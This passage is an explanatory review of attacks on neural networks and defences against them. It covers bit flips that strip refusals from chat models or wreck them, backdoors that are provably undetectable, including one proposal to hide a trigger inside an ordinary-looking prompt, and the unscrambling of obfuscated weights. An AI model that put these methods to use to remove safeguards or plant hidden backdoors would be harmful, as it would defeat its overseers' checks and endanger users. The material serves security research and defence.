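In September 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues described a method closer to the vanishing type in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. It relies on the gates through which many neurons in a chatbot pass on a signal. The slope of a gate's response is 0.5 when its input is around zero but only about 0.05 in size when the input is −4, so a weight behind a gate at −4 receives about a tenth of the correction during training. The researchers first train a disposable copy of the model on some of the forbidden material and note which gates open further. They then train the original to keep those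 gates nearly shut when it processes such material.

Unlike SpecDef, gradient sealing can target one subject and leave other training possible. After fine-tuning on economics, three sealed models predicted new economics text almost exactly as well as unprotected ones.

The protection is modest and uneven. In one set of tests, the attacker taught models facts about invented authors, and the defender had prepared with other facts about the same authors. Li and colleagues recorded the attacker's highest score while the model kept at least 90% of its usefulness. For the smallest Llama model, that score was 28% with sealing, 31% with the best rival method and 50% without a defence. For Qwen3.5 9B, it was 98% with or without sealing. When the defender had prepared with exactly the facts the attacker later used, sealing halved Qwen's score midway through the attack, but the highest score was still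 96%.

Late in the attack, a sealed model scored 34% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 65% for an unprotected one. Representation noising did nearly as well, at 36%. Other researchers had retrained a model with that defence in about 30 steps, so this attack, which used a single low learning rate, was probably too mild to separate strong defences from weak ones.

Measurements inside one model show that the attacker's training weakened the seal. At release, the average slope of the chosen gates on forbidden material was 23% lower than in the original model. Ten rounds of the attacker's training reversed about 70% of that reduction. Li and colleagues tested only ordinary fine-tuning, not an attacker who knows about the seal and tries to reopen the gates before training.

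## Flipped bits in stored weights

A hardware fault can change a single weight enormously, whereas retraining usually changes many weights slightly. An attacker who can cause such faults doesn't need to train the model at all. In real networks, a few weights matter far more than the rest, so altering only those few can substantially change the network's behaviour.

### How much one bit can change

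A computer stores each weight as a short row of bits, each either 0 or 1. To save memory, companies often convert a finished model's weights to 8-bit integers, which the program multiplies by a shared scale when the model runs. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, give the usual rule for reading such an integer from its bits, b₇ to b₀:

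q = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀

The bits of the integer 3 are 00000011.

- Flipping the lowest bit gives 00000010, which is 2.
- Flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125.

With a scale of 0.01, the first flip changes a weight of 0.03 to 0.02, and the second changes it to −1.25.

Models that don't store their weights as integers usually use a 16-bit floating-point format, which has separate bits for the sign, the exponent and the digits. The exponent sets the size of the number, so a flip there can do even more damage. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.5. It becomes about 0.5005 if its lowest bit flips, −0.5 if the sign bit flips, and 32,768 if the top exponent bit flips.

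Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip bits by accident. Attackers can also flip them deliberately with Rowhammer, in which one program corrupts memory belonging to another program on the same machine. These flips change the running copy of a model but not the file on disk, so a checksum of the file would still match, and reloading the model would repair it. People who have their own copy of a model can change it more easily in other ways, so bit flips mainly threaten models that someone else is running.

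### Random flips

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped a random 0.03% of the bits in the main weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, and repeated this 500 times. The intact model had a perplexity of about 25. In most trials perplexity stayed near that level, but in 26 it rose above 100, their threshold for catastrophic failure, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

Every trial flipped a great many bits, so the trials would have had similar results if all bits mattered about equally. Liu and Chen examined some of the failures and found bits that could each ruin the model alone, which they call single points of failure. They confirmed one such bit in each of three models. Flipping it raised perplexity from 25 to about 2,480 in OPT-125M, from 5 to about 21,800 in Llama 2 7B, and from 6 to about 428,000 in Qwen2.5 7B.

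The failure rate gives a rough idea of how rare these bits are. If OPT-125M has n fatal bits, each with a 0.03% chance of flipping, and fails when any of them flips, its chance of failure is 1 − 0.9997^n. This equals the observed 5.2% when n is about 180, out of the model's hundreds of millions of bits. The true number could be lower, since some failures may have come from several flips acting together.

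All three confirmed faults were in the top bit of a weight, but the weight's position mattered too. The error a flip causes is the change in the weight times the weight's input. In one layer of OPT-125M, most inputs were between −0.2 and 0.2, but one reached about 6. If a flip changes a weight by −1.28, as in the example above, the size of the error is at most about 0.26 for an ordinary input and about 7.7 for the extreme one. The three fatal bits all belonged to weights whose inputs were among the largest 0.3% in their layers.

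Larger models usually kept working after heavy random damage. Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials on each of four other models, again flipping 0.03% of the bits. Qwen2.5 7B failed in only 34 trials, though each trial flipped nearly 16 million bits. Llama 2 7B failed once. These models have a lot of redundancy, but it doesn't cover every bit.

Random faults can also weaken a model's safety without making its output look broken. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a random two-bit fault in Qwen3.6 27B, running as a tool-using agent. The researchers picked this fault because it had already made the agent obey instructions planted in the material it was reading. In one group of tests, the fault raised the success rate of such attacks from 57% to 92%. Random faults also made this model take harmful actions more often, but had no such consistent effect on two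 other models.

### Chosen flips

Someone who can choose which bit to flip can ruin a large model by flipping just one. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan did this to seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. With weights stored in a 16-bit format, the models scored between 53% and 77% on a broad multiple-choice test before the flip and zero after it. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for extreme values would not have caught it.

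The 8-bit versions were somewhat harder to break. One flip in the integer weights pushed accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. These versions also keep a few numbers in a 16-bit format, and when the attacker could alter those too, one flip was enough in all 14. The accuracy figures come from only 100 questions and the best of three runs, but a fall to zero is too large to be a sampling error.

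Protecting the most vulnerable part of a network may not help much. In the 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, flipping any one of 52 bits was enough to push the multiple-choice score below guessing. When Guo and colleagues excluded the component that contained many of the damaging bits, they still found 18 others that had the same effect.

Flipping many of the bits that attackers choose has little effect, however. Wang and colleagues compared five methods of choosing bits and tested the top 64 candidates from each, one at a time. Of the 320 candidates, 120 cut accuracy by at least half in Mistral 7B, but only three did in Gemma 2 2B. An attacker who can test the candidates on a private copy can discard the ones that fail, so a low success rate per candidate gives little protection.

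### Refusals and number formats

Removing refusals takes more flips, because the attacker wants the rest of the model to keep working. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) stopped ten open chat models from refusing by flipping 5 to 25 bits in each. The models had 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, and the larger ones were not consistently harder to attack. Attack success rates ranged from 80% to 98%, and average accuracy on ordinary tests fell by 2.3 percentage points. By comparison, editing these models' weights to erase a refusal direction changes at least 700 million weights.

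More thorough safety training made the attack slightly harder. The attack took 5 to 20 bit flips on Vicuna models, which were trained only on example answers, and 13 to 25 on models also trained on human preferences.

Most bit-flip studies only simulate the faults in software, but Coalson and colleagues also produced them on a real graphics card. They removed refusals from five models, with success rates of 69% to 91%. The card's error correction, which can repair isolated flips, was turned off. They say it is commonly left off because it can use 6% of the memory and slow the card by 10%.

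Their measurements suggest that these flips work differently from erasing the refusal direction. The models complied even though the internal refusal signal was not suppressed. This fits the earlier evidence that recognising a harmful request is partly separate from refusing it, and it means that protecting the refusal direction alone might not stop a bit-flip attack.

The success of a bit-flip attack depends heavily on the format in which the model stores its weights. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks on three chat models in four formats. The table gives the attack success rate after 25 and 150 flips. Before any flips, the rate was between 4% and 18%.

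| Format | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 87%, then 85% | 79%, then 93% | 92%, then 87% |
| 8-bit floating point | 13%, then 57% | 3%, then 1% | 17%, then 67% |
| 8-bit integer | 52%, then 86% | 26%, then 74% | 32%, then 80% |
| 4-bit integer | 84%, then 85% | 42%, then 85% | 81%, then 81% |

Zahran and colleagues had expected the smaller formats to resist better because they lack the exponent bits that allow one flip to change a 16-bit weight so much. That can't be the whole explanation, since the most resistant format, 8-bit floating point, has exponent bits too. The 4-bit integers also resisted less than the 8-bit ones. The same learned constraint was much easier or harder to remove depending on the number format used to store the weights, which has nothing to do with whether anyone could interpret them.

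### What the attacker has to know

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan attack a model's accuracy, and Coalson and colleagues attack its refusals. Both attacks use the exact weights and their gradients, but neither requires the attacker to know what any neuron represents, so opacity doesn't block them. Keeping the weights secret can block them, although this works less well when a private model is based on a public one.

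Coalson and colleagues measured this by choosing bits on one model and flipping the bits in the same positions in another.

| What the two models share | Target model | Success with bits chosen on the other model | Success with bits chosen on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, pretraining and first stage of fine-tuning | Tulu 3 8B | 70.4% | 86.8% |
| Architecture and pretraining | Llama 2 7B | 49.1% | 86.8% |
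| Architecture only | Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 19.5% | 90.6% |

A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result secret may therefore be only partly protected. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in models that interpret images. They chose bits in the public Llama 2 7B, without using the weights of three image models built on it, then flipped the corresponding bits in those models. All 64 bits chosen by one method cut each model's accuracy by at least half.

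In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim that an attacker needs to know only a model's architecture, because they can work out which bits to flip from any public model with the same design. Flipping between 1 and 24 bits reduced four 4-bit models to roughly the accuracy of guessing. But the researchers tested each public model on new tasks, rather than a second model with different weights. Their results are good evidence that the same bits matter for many tasks, but only weakly support the claim that an attacker can do without the weights.

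Controlling a damaged model's exact output is harder than ruining the model. *TFL* (2026) notes that most earlier bit-flip attacks on language models caused general damage without controlling particular outputs, and presents a method for targeting chosen outputs. Almalky and colleagues also tried a simple targeted attack, which made models choose answer C on a multiple-choice test. Two flips achieved this every time in Llama 2 7B, but the attacker needed access to the test questions, just as an attacker using fine-tuning needs examples of the target behaviour.

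### Spreading the effect of each weight

Single points of failure arise where a damaged weight meets a very large input, so Liu and Chen designed a defence that spreads large inputs over many weights. It relies on rotation, a calculation that mixes a list of numbers without changing the list's overall length in the geometric sense. If a program rotates a layer's inputs and its weights to match, the output stays the same:

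xW = (xQ)(QᵀW)

Here x is the input, W is the grid of weights, and Q is the rotation. Qᵀ reverses Q, so the two cancel.

Suppose a layer has the inputs (8, 0, 0, 0) and the weights (3, 1, 0, 0). The output is 8 × 3 = 24. One rotation turns the inputs into (4, 4, 4, 4) and the weights into (2, 1, 2, 1). The output is still 4 × (2 + 1 + 2 + 1) = 24.

Suppose a fault lowers one weight by 10. Before the rotation, this changes the output by 80 if it hits the first weight and by nothing if it hits any other. After the rotation, it changes the output by 40 whichever weight it hits. The maximum error shrinks by a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs, so spreading one large input over 4,096 positions makes the maximum error 64 times smaller. The defence adds no backup weights, but some previously harmless faults now cause small errors.

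Liu and Chen rotate the weights once, before the model goes into use, and rotate the inputs every time it runs. They mix the largest inputs most thoroughly. They tested four models with random bit flips, running 1,000 trials on each. No model failed in any trial, and perplexity never rose above 16.

They then let an attacker choose the bits one at a time, using the gradients of the defended model. Without a defence, all eight models crossed the failure threshold within 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, OPT-125M failed at the 79th flip and Qwen2.5 0.5B at the 99th, and the other six had not failed after 100. Qwen2.5 7B also kept roughly its normal accuracy on three tests of knowledge and common sense.

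The overhead was modest on the four models timed. Processing a prompt took 5% to 14% longer, generating each further token took up to 10% longer, and the models needed less than 0.6% more storage.

Much of the benefit doesn't depend on knowing which inputs are large. QuaRot, a rotation that other researchers designed to compress models, mixes the inputs without singling out the largest. It protected the five larger models about as well as Liu and Chen's method, although it failed sooner on the three smallest and usually slowed the models down more. But when Liu and Chen kept their partial mixing and assigned the inputs to it at random, Llama 2 7B collapsed. Measuring the network therefore let them protect it with less computation.

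Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows everything about the defence. For each of the three single-bit faults they had confirmed, they calculated how many bits this attacker would have to flip in the rotated model to reproduce the same error. The attacker would need 1,906 flips for OPT-125M, 6,133 for Qwen2.5 7B and 12,197 for Llama 2 7B. Two defences that didn't use rotation raised the number to six at most.

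These figures overstate the protection, because an attacker need not reproduce an old fault if a new one would work. OPT-125M had failed after 79 flips in the test with gradients, far fewer than 1,906. Liu and Chen say their figures are not a lower limit on what an attack would take. They did not search for the easiest attack for someone who knows the defence, so how well it would work against such an attacker is unknown.

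The tests also let the attacker change only the main integer weights, not the scales, the defence's own data, or the numbers that represent individual tokens or adjust signals between layers. This omission could matter a great deal. In the attacks by Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, the 8-bit version of Gemma 3 12B survived any single flip they tried in its integer weights, but one flip was enough when they could also alter the numbers left in 16-bit format, which included some of those that adjust signals between layers.

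Liu and Chen also did not test whether rotation preserves refusals, which an attacker can remove while leaving perplexity and accuracy almost unchanged. Rotation does not protect against retraining. Because it preserves lengths, ordinary gradient descent works the same on the rotated weights as on the originals, apart from rounding.

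## Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Most of the attackers discussed so far wanted to remove a constraint, and the network's opacity did little to stop them. Opacity can also help an attacker, because an owner who cannot read a network cannot easily tell that someone has changed it. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that in some networks no feasible search would reveal such a change, even to an owner who has every weight.

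*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The bank tests the network on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it secretly sells customers advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the requested sum, to get their loans approved.

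The paper defines two levels of undetectability, which differ in what the bank can examine. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if someone who can only submit applications and see the decisions cannot feasibly find an application for which the backdoored network and the original give different decisions. It is white-box undetectable if nobody can feasibly tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with the weights, the architecture and the training data.

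### A signature check inside a classifier

The black-box backdoor uses digital signatures, which software companies also use to show that an update is genuine. The signer has a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. With the signing key, the signer can produce a signature, a string of digits that fits one particular message. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a signature fits, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the signing key, even after seeing many signed messages.

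The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. It treats most of each loan application as the message and a few insignificant digits as the signature. The checker overrides the network's ordinary decision only when the signature matches the message. If a valid signature is as hard to guess as a random 128-bit key, a bank that tested a billion applications every second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of triggering the backdoor.

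This method works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and nearly all of cryptography already depends on them.

An auditor who opens the file might notice the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it. But the auditor could not find an application that triggers the backdoor, because the network contains only the verification key. The backdoor satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, as it would remain secure even if everything except the secret key were published.

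Retraining may not remove the backdoor either. The same paper proves that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same outputs but its weights never change under gradient descent. Changing any single weight in the rebuilt network doesn't affect its outputs, so the gradient is zero. Fine-tuning the network as a precaution would therefore leave the backdoor in place, though an owner who recognised the added redundancy could presumably undo it.

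### Weights that only look random

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of networks, trained by a method called Random Fourier Features. The training program draws the weights of the single hidden layer at random and never adjusts them, so training changes only the output layer. Each hidden neuron adds an offset to the weighted sum of its inputs, then takes a cosine that repeats whenever the sum grows by 1. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the cosine values, and the sign of that sum is the network's decision.

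The attacker follows the training procedure exactly, on the client's data, and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Untampered random weights are drawn from a bell curve, so they form a featureless fuzzy ball when plotted in many dimensions. The attacker's weights look the same from almost every angle, but along one secret direction they fall into thin parallel layers. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* compares these layers to a stack of pancakes.

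The secret direction supplies the key, which shifts every neuron's wave by about half a cycle when added to an input. For example, if the key raises a neuron's total from 0.1 to 0.6, its cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81. Every neuron's cosine reverses in this way, so a weighted sum of −3 becomes 3 and a rejection becomes an approval. In a network without the backdoor, adding the key would shift each wave by a different amount, so the cosines would not all reverse.

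To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish the layered weights from ordinary random ones, a problem known as continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers had already shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. The white-box guarantee holds if these lattice problems are hard.

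Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs zero when the total of its inputs is negative. This version assumes nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a group of points, all connected to one another, hidden in a large random graph.

Both white-box backdoors use the same key on every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the alteration can work out the key by subtraction. The signature version avoids this weakness.

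In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues reported in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that they had built the lattice-based version with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests of the weights and behaviour found no difference from clean networks. They did not reproduce the argument for why detection is hard, and a few tests that detect nothing are much weaker evidence than a proof. But the experiment suggests that an attacker would not need specialised cryptographic tools.

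### An honest reason to hide a model's workings

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained in any way, provided that honest developers obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same and runs at a comparable speed but is very hard to understand. Developers have legitimate reasons to obfuscate their networks, since someone with the weights might copy the design or recover private training data.

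The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator of this kind is secure if, for any two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of the two a given obfuscated program came from.

This guarantee protects honest developers' secrets, but it can also hide a backdoor. Suppose a public formula stretches any 128-bit number, the seed, into a 256-bit number that looks random. The argument compares three versions of a network, padded to the same size:

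- The clean version has no backdoor.
- The dummy version has a check that triggers the backdoor if the formula turns part of the input into a particular 256-bit number, which the developer picked at random. The formula can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible numbers, so there is at most one chance in 2^128 that any input could pass the check. The dummy version therefore almost certainly behaves exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
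- The backdoored version has the same check, but with a number that the attacker produced from a secret seed. Nobody can feasibly tell such a number from a random one, so this version is indistinguishable from the dummy. The attacker, who knows the seed, can pass the check.

An auditor therefore cannot distinguish the backdoored version from the clean one. Kalavasis and colleagues also add a signature check, so that someone who sees one triggering input cannot make others. For language models, they propose hiding the trigger inside an ordinary-looking prompt.

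They describe the constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. They also consider the comparison contrived, because even the honest networks must contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary training does not produce. Developers who hide models on users' devices rely on methods that need less computation but lack this guarantee. Even a perfect obfuscator would have a drawback for a model's buyers, because it would prevent auditors as well as thieves from understanding the model.

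### A system that fails on chosen faces

Irad Zehavi, Roee Nitzan and the cryptographer Adi Shamir planted a very precise backdoor in a working face-recognition system (*Facial Misrecognition Systems*, 2023). The system turns each photograph into a list of 512 numbers and decides that two photographs show the same person if their lists are close enough. The researchers changed only the weights of the last layer, with no further training, and made the system fail on people they had chosen.

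In attacks on ten celebrities, targeted one at a time, the altered system failed to match two photographs of the same celebrity 97.02% to 98.31% of the time. Another change made it judge photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson to show the same person 98.47% of the time. Accuracy on everyone else usually fell by less than 0.05%. Several attackers could each add a backdoor to the same model without knowing about the others, and the backdoors barely interfered with one another.

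The targeted people didn't have to wear anything unusual, and nobody had to edit their photographs. Defences that look for a trigger pattern would therefore find nothing. However, there is no proof that this backdoor is undetectable. The researchers found a way to detect it, then designed a variant that evades that method.

The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed an early version of the study in *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems* (2023), a post on his blog, Schneier on Security. He called the attack weird because it requires access to the system's internals, but he considered the result important because "we have no idea how those weights work".

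The attackers knew that the weights produce similar lists of 512 numbers for photographs of the same person, and they didn't need to know what each number means. That general fact and some photographs of the targets were enough to make a change with very few side effects. Fine-tuning a chatbot to write insecure code can be much less precise, because its effects sometimes spread to unrelated answers.

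### Deeper networks

The white-box proofs of 2022 do not cover modern networks, where training adjusts many layers and could erase a pattern hidden in the initial random numbers. Three groups tried to close this gap in 2026.

Trained weights follow no known distribution, so it is hard to define what a clean network should look like. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) get around this in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* by adding slight random noise to some of the weights of a trained image classifier. Under certain conditions, the noise does not change the classifier's decisions. They prove that distinguishing a noisy backdoored classifier from a noisy clean one is at least as hard as sparse PCA, a standard statistical problem for which no efficient method is known. In sparse PCA, the task is to detect a slight extra spread in the data along an unknown direction that involves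 only a few of many measurements.

On a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time and lowered the model's accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across all experiments, three existing detectors scored an average of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is no better than random guessing. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only in some cases.

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that the noisy clean classifier is an artificial standard of comparison, since ordinary training doesn't produce such weights. A buyer who knew this might refuse any model that contained the noise. Their own attack strengthens a direction that the network has already learned for telling two kinds of image apart. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture that the backdoor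 is undetectable but do not prove it.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for a restricted class of deep networks. The first layer must be random, frozen and smaller than the input. The later layers can learn, but they must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel brightness values. The backdoor lets its owner alter any input substantially while leaving the output almost unchanged, which could help someone get a security system to accept a false match.

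To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret pattern and then draws random weights that nearly cancel it out. Honestly drawn weights also nearly cancel some patterns, but nobody can feasibly find those patterns. Both kinds of network therefore have such patterns, and the trainer's only advantage is knowing one. Someone with unlimited computing power could find one by trying every pattern, but still could not reliably tell whether anyone had planted it.

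Suppose the first layer turns n inputs into m numbers. Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, a detector can beat guessing by at most √(m/n), while the advantage the backdoor gives its owner grows as 2^(n/m). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, these values are 0.1 and 2^100. Compressing the input more makes the backdoor both harder to detect and more powerful.

The same paper exposes a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022. Someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that fool that network more effectively than inputs made with the key. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds, but the backdoor may not let its owner do anything that other people can't.

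### What the proofs leave open

These results prove that such backdoors can exist under stated assumptions, but nobody has found one in a deployed model. None of the white-box proofs covers current chatbots as companies ordinarily train them. Aleksander Mądry, a machine learning researcher at MIT, says in Quanta Magazine that proofs become far harder for networks with many layers, because each layer's effects cascade into the next. The cryptographer Yuval Ishai expects the theory to matter eventually, as most theoretical advances in cryptography have. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because inspection would not reveal a successful backdoor of this kind.

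The attacker also needs a lot of control. In the white-box constructions, the attacker chooses the random numbers or edits the weights directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that someone who can only poison the training data, by labelling examples according to a secret rule, cannot get the same protection. If ordinary training can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training. The attacker cannot install a rule by poisoning if it is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

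That defence requires the defender to already have inputs that trigger the backdoor. These are hard to get, because access to the weights does not provide them and an attacker can make them rare. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It would help a company that had caught several attacks more than it would help one inspecting a newly bought model.

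A client could also check the training instead of the finished network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training. This method suits a client who only needs computing power better than one who relies on the company to decide how to train the network.

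### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2022 paper's co-author Or Zamir argued that owners might clean a network without detecting anything, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into proofs, drawing on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 3 and 4, a user picks a random number, say 8, and asks the program for 3 + 8, which is 1, and 4 − 8, which is 6. The user then has the program add 1 and 6, which gives 7, the right answer. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common answer, without finding out which inputs are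 faulty.

A backdoor is harder to correct because the attacker chooses which inputs go wrong. The defender therefore has to query the network on inputs that each look like an ordinary random input. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, but the attacker has made it output 99 when x is 10. The defender queries two random points, perhaps 4 and 7, and gets 14 and 23. The straight line through them gives 32 at x = 10, the correct value. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median to guard against the occasional corrupted output.

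This method needs no access to the weights, so it works just as well on an opaque network. The number of questions does not grow with the number of input variables, although small errors do in the basic version. The method's security doesn't depend on how the attacker built the network, but it does require the true answers to lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the right answers to questions put to a chatbot have any such structure. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

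A simpler defence, randomised smoothing, averages the network's answers to slightly altered copies of an input. The 2022 paper proves that this can neutralise a backdoor if the random alterations are much larger than the attacker's. But an attacker who expects smoothing can corrupt the network's answers to all inputs near a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too. The 2024 method avoids this problem by querying the network at points across the whole range of inputs.

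Another approach is to catch the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which the attacker builds a backdoor around a randomly chosen input, and the defender then has to say whether a given input is the trigger. The defender can learn the network's usual behaviour from random examples, which rarely activate the backdoor, and check whether the network's output on the given input fits that behaviour. With unlimited computing power, this works if the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs. The more flexible the network, the smaller that share has to be.

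With realistic computing power, the defence still works for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. It fails for general programs of moderate size if indistinguishability obfuscation and some related cryptography are possible. Neural networks can imitate such programs, so this limits how far the approach can extend. The defence also requires the trigger to be chosen at random, because attackers who pick their own trigger can easily make the backdoor undetectable.

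### Whom the opacity protects

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code. The compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, inserts it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a forum post on Thompson's argument, notes that a skilled engineer could still find the backdoor in the machine instructions. Nobody can yet read a large neural network this way. The post concludes that while this remains true, anyone who can write to the weights can plant a backdoor, and that security therefore requires interpretability research.

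Interpretability could well expose ordinary backdoors, but not necessarily the ones in these proofs. The auditors in the proofs already have every weight and may use any efficient method of analysis, but they don't know a secret. A better explanation of the network would not reveal that secret unless it also broke the cryptography.

An attacker who wants to stop a chatbot from refusing requests can score its compliance and use the gradient to raise that score. An owner looking for a well-hidden backdoor has no such score, because the network behaves correctly on every input the owner can think of. Opacity therefore does little to hinder an attacker who removes refusals, and it helps one who plants a backdoor to hide it.

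By Swire's argument, secrecy also helps the attacker here, because whoever planted the backdoor knows something the owner does not. Opacity can still protect an owner against an intruder who must guess which weights to change, but it works against an owner who received the network from someone else, or whose copy an intruder has already altered. Most people who use large models get them from someone else, since few can train one themselves.

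An honest trainer can use the same mathematics. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a trainer can use a planted pattern to prove who trained a network, because nobody else can feasibly produce a pattern that works as well. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes protective uses for signature-based backdoors. In these cases the owner benefits from holding a key, which opacity alone does not provide.

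## Hidden weights on users' devices, and protection by keys

Companies also use secret keys when they put a private model on a phone or another device that somebody else controls. The device's owner can copy its files and read its memory, so the weights would normally not stay secret. Some systems therefore scramble the weights first, deliberately adding opacity that the developer knows how to undo. An attacker who unscrambles the weights can fine-tune away the model's refusals, as with any downloaded model.

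### Shuffling and rescaling

Many processors have a protected area (a trusted execution environment) that even the device's operating system cannot read. Running a whole network there can make it up to 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). A common compromise is to have the device's graphics chip do the heavy multiplication with scrambled weights, while the protected area holds the small secret needed to unscramble the results.

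Suppose a layer receives the inputs (1, 2) and has three neurons with the weights (3, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 0). Its outputs are 5, 9 and 2. Before shipping the model, the developer moves the third neuron to the front, then multiplies the three sets of weights by 3, 2 and 0.5.

- The graphics chip holds the weights (6, 0), (6, 2) and (0.5, 2), and calculates 6, 10 and 4.5.
- The protected area divides these results by 3, 2 and 0.5, which gives 2, 5 and 9.
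- It then moves the first result to the end, which gives 5, 9 and 2.

The model works exactly as before because the protected area reverses every change. The reversal takes one division per output, while the graphics chip does one multiplication per weight. If each neuron has 768 weights, the protected area does well under 1% of the layer's arithmetic.

### Matching directions

Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of dividing image classifiers between the protected area and the graphics chip. One of them, ShadowNet, scrambled the weights it exposed, but the researchers used a public model to recover 95% of them. On average, their stolen copies were 4.28 times as accurate as copies made using only the protected model's answers. Copies stolen from a model with no protection were no more accurate.

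In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues explain why such scrambling fails for language models too. Companies usually fine-tune a public model, which hardly changes the direction of each neuron's weights, meaning their proportions to one another. Shuffling and rescaling don't change the direction either.

In the example above, suppose the public model's neurons have the weights (3.1, 1), (1, 3.9) and (2, 0.1). The attacker sees a scrambled neuron with the weights (6, 2), where the second weight is 0.33 times the first. In the public neurons this ratio is 0.32, 3.9 and 0.05, so the first is clearly the match. The scrambled neuron's weight vector is about 1.94 times as long as the matching public one, which is close to the secret factor of 2.

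Wang and colleagues tried this on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights, using five scrambling schemes. In the tests they analysed in detail, they recovered 99.98% to 100% of the original order. After a little training on the protected model's answers, the lengths were more than 98% accurate. The stolen copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies made from answers alone, compared with 1.70 times for an unprotected model.

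The number of possible secrets gave no protection, because an attacker can match the neurons one at a time. There are more than 2^6,000 ways to order 768 neurons, far more than the 2^128 possible values of a typical encryption key, but matching them takes at most 768 × 768, or about 590,000, comparisons.

The attack depends on having a public model related to the private one. Wang and colleagues say that simple scrambling may still protect a model trained from scratch.

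### A repair and its failure

Wang and colleagues proposed a repair called ArrowCloak, which changes the directions as well. It adds a different multiple of one secret set of weights to each neuron's weights. If the secret weights are (1, 1), adding four times them to (6, 2) gives (10, 6). For the inputs (1, 2), the graphics chip now calculates 22 instead of 10. The protected area calculates 3 from the secret weights and the same inputs, then subtracts 4 × 3 from 22 to get 10.

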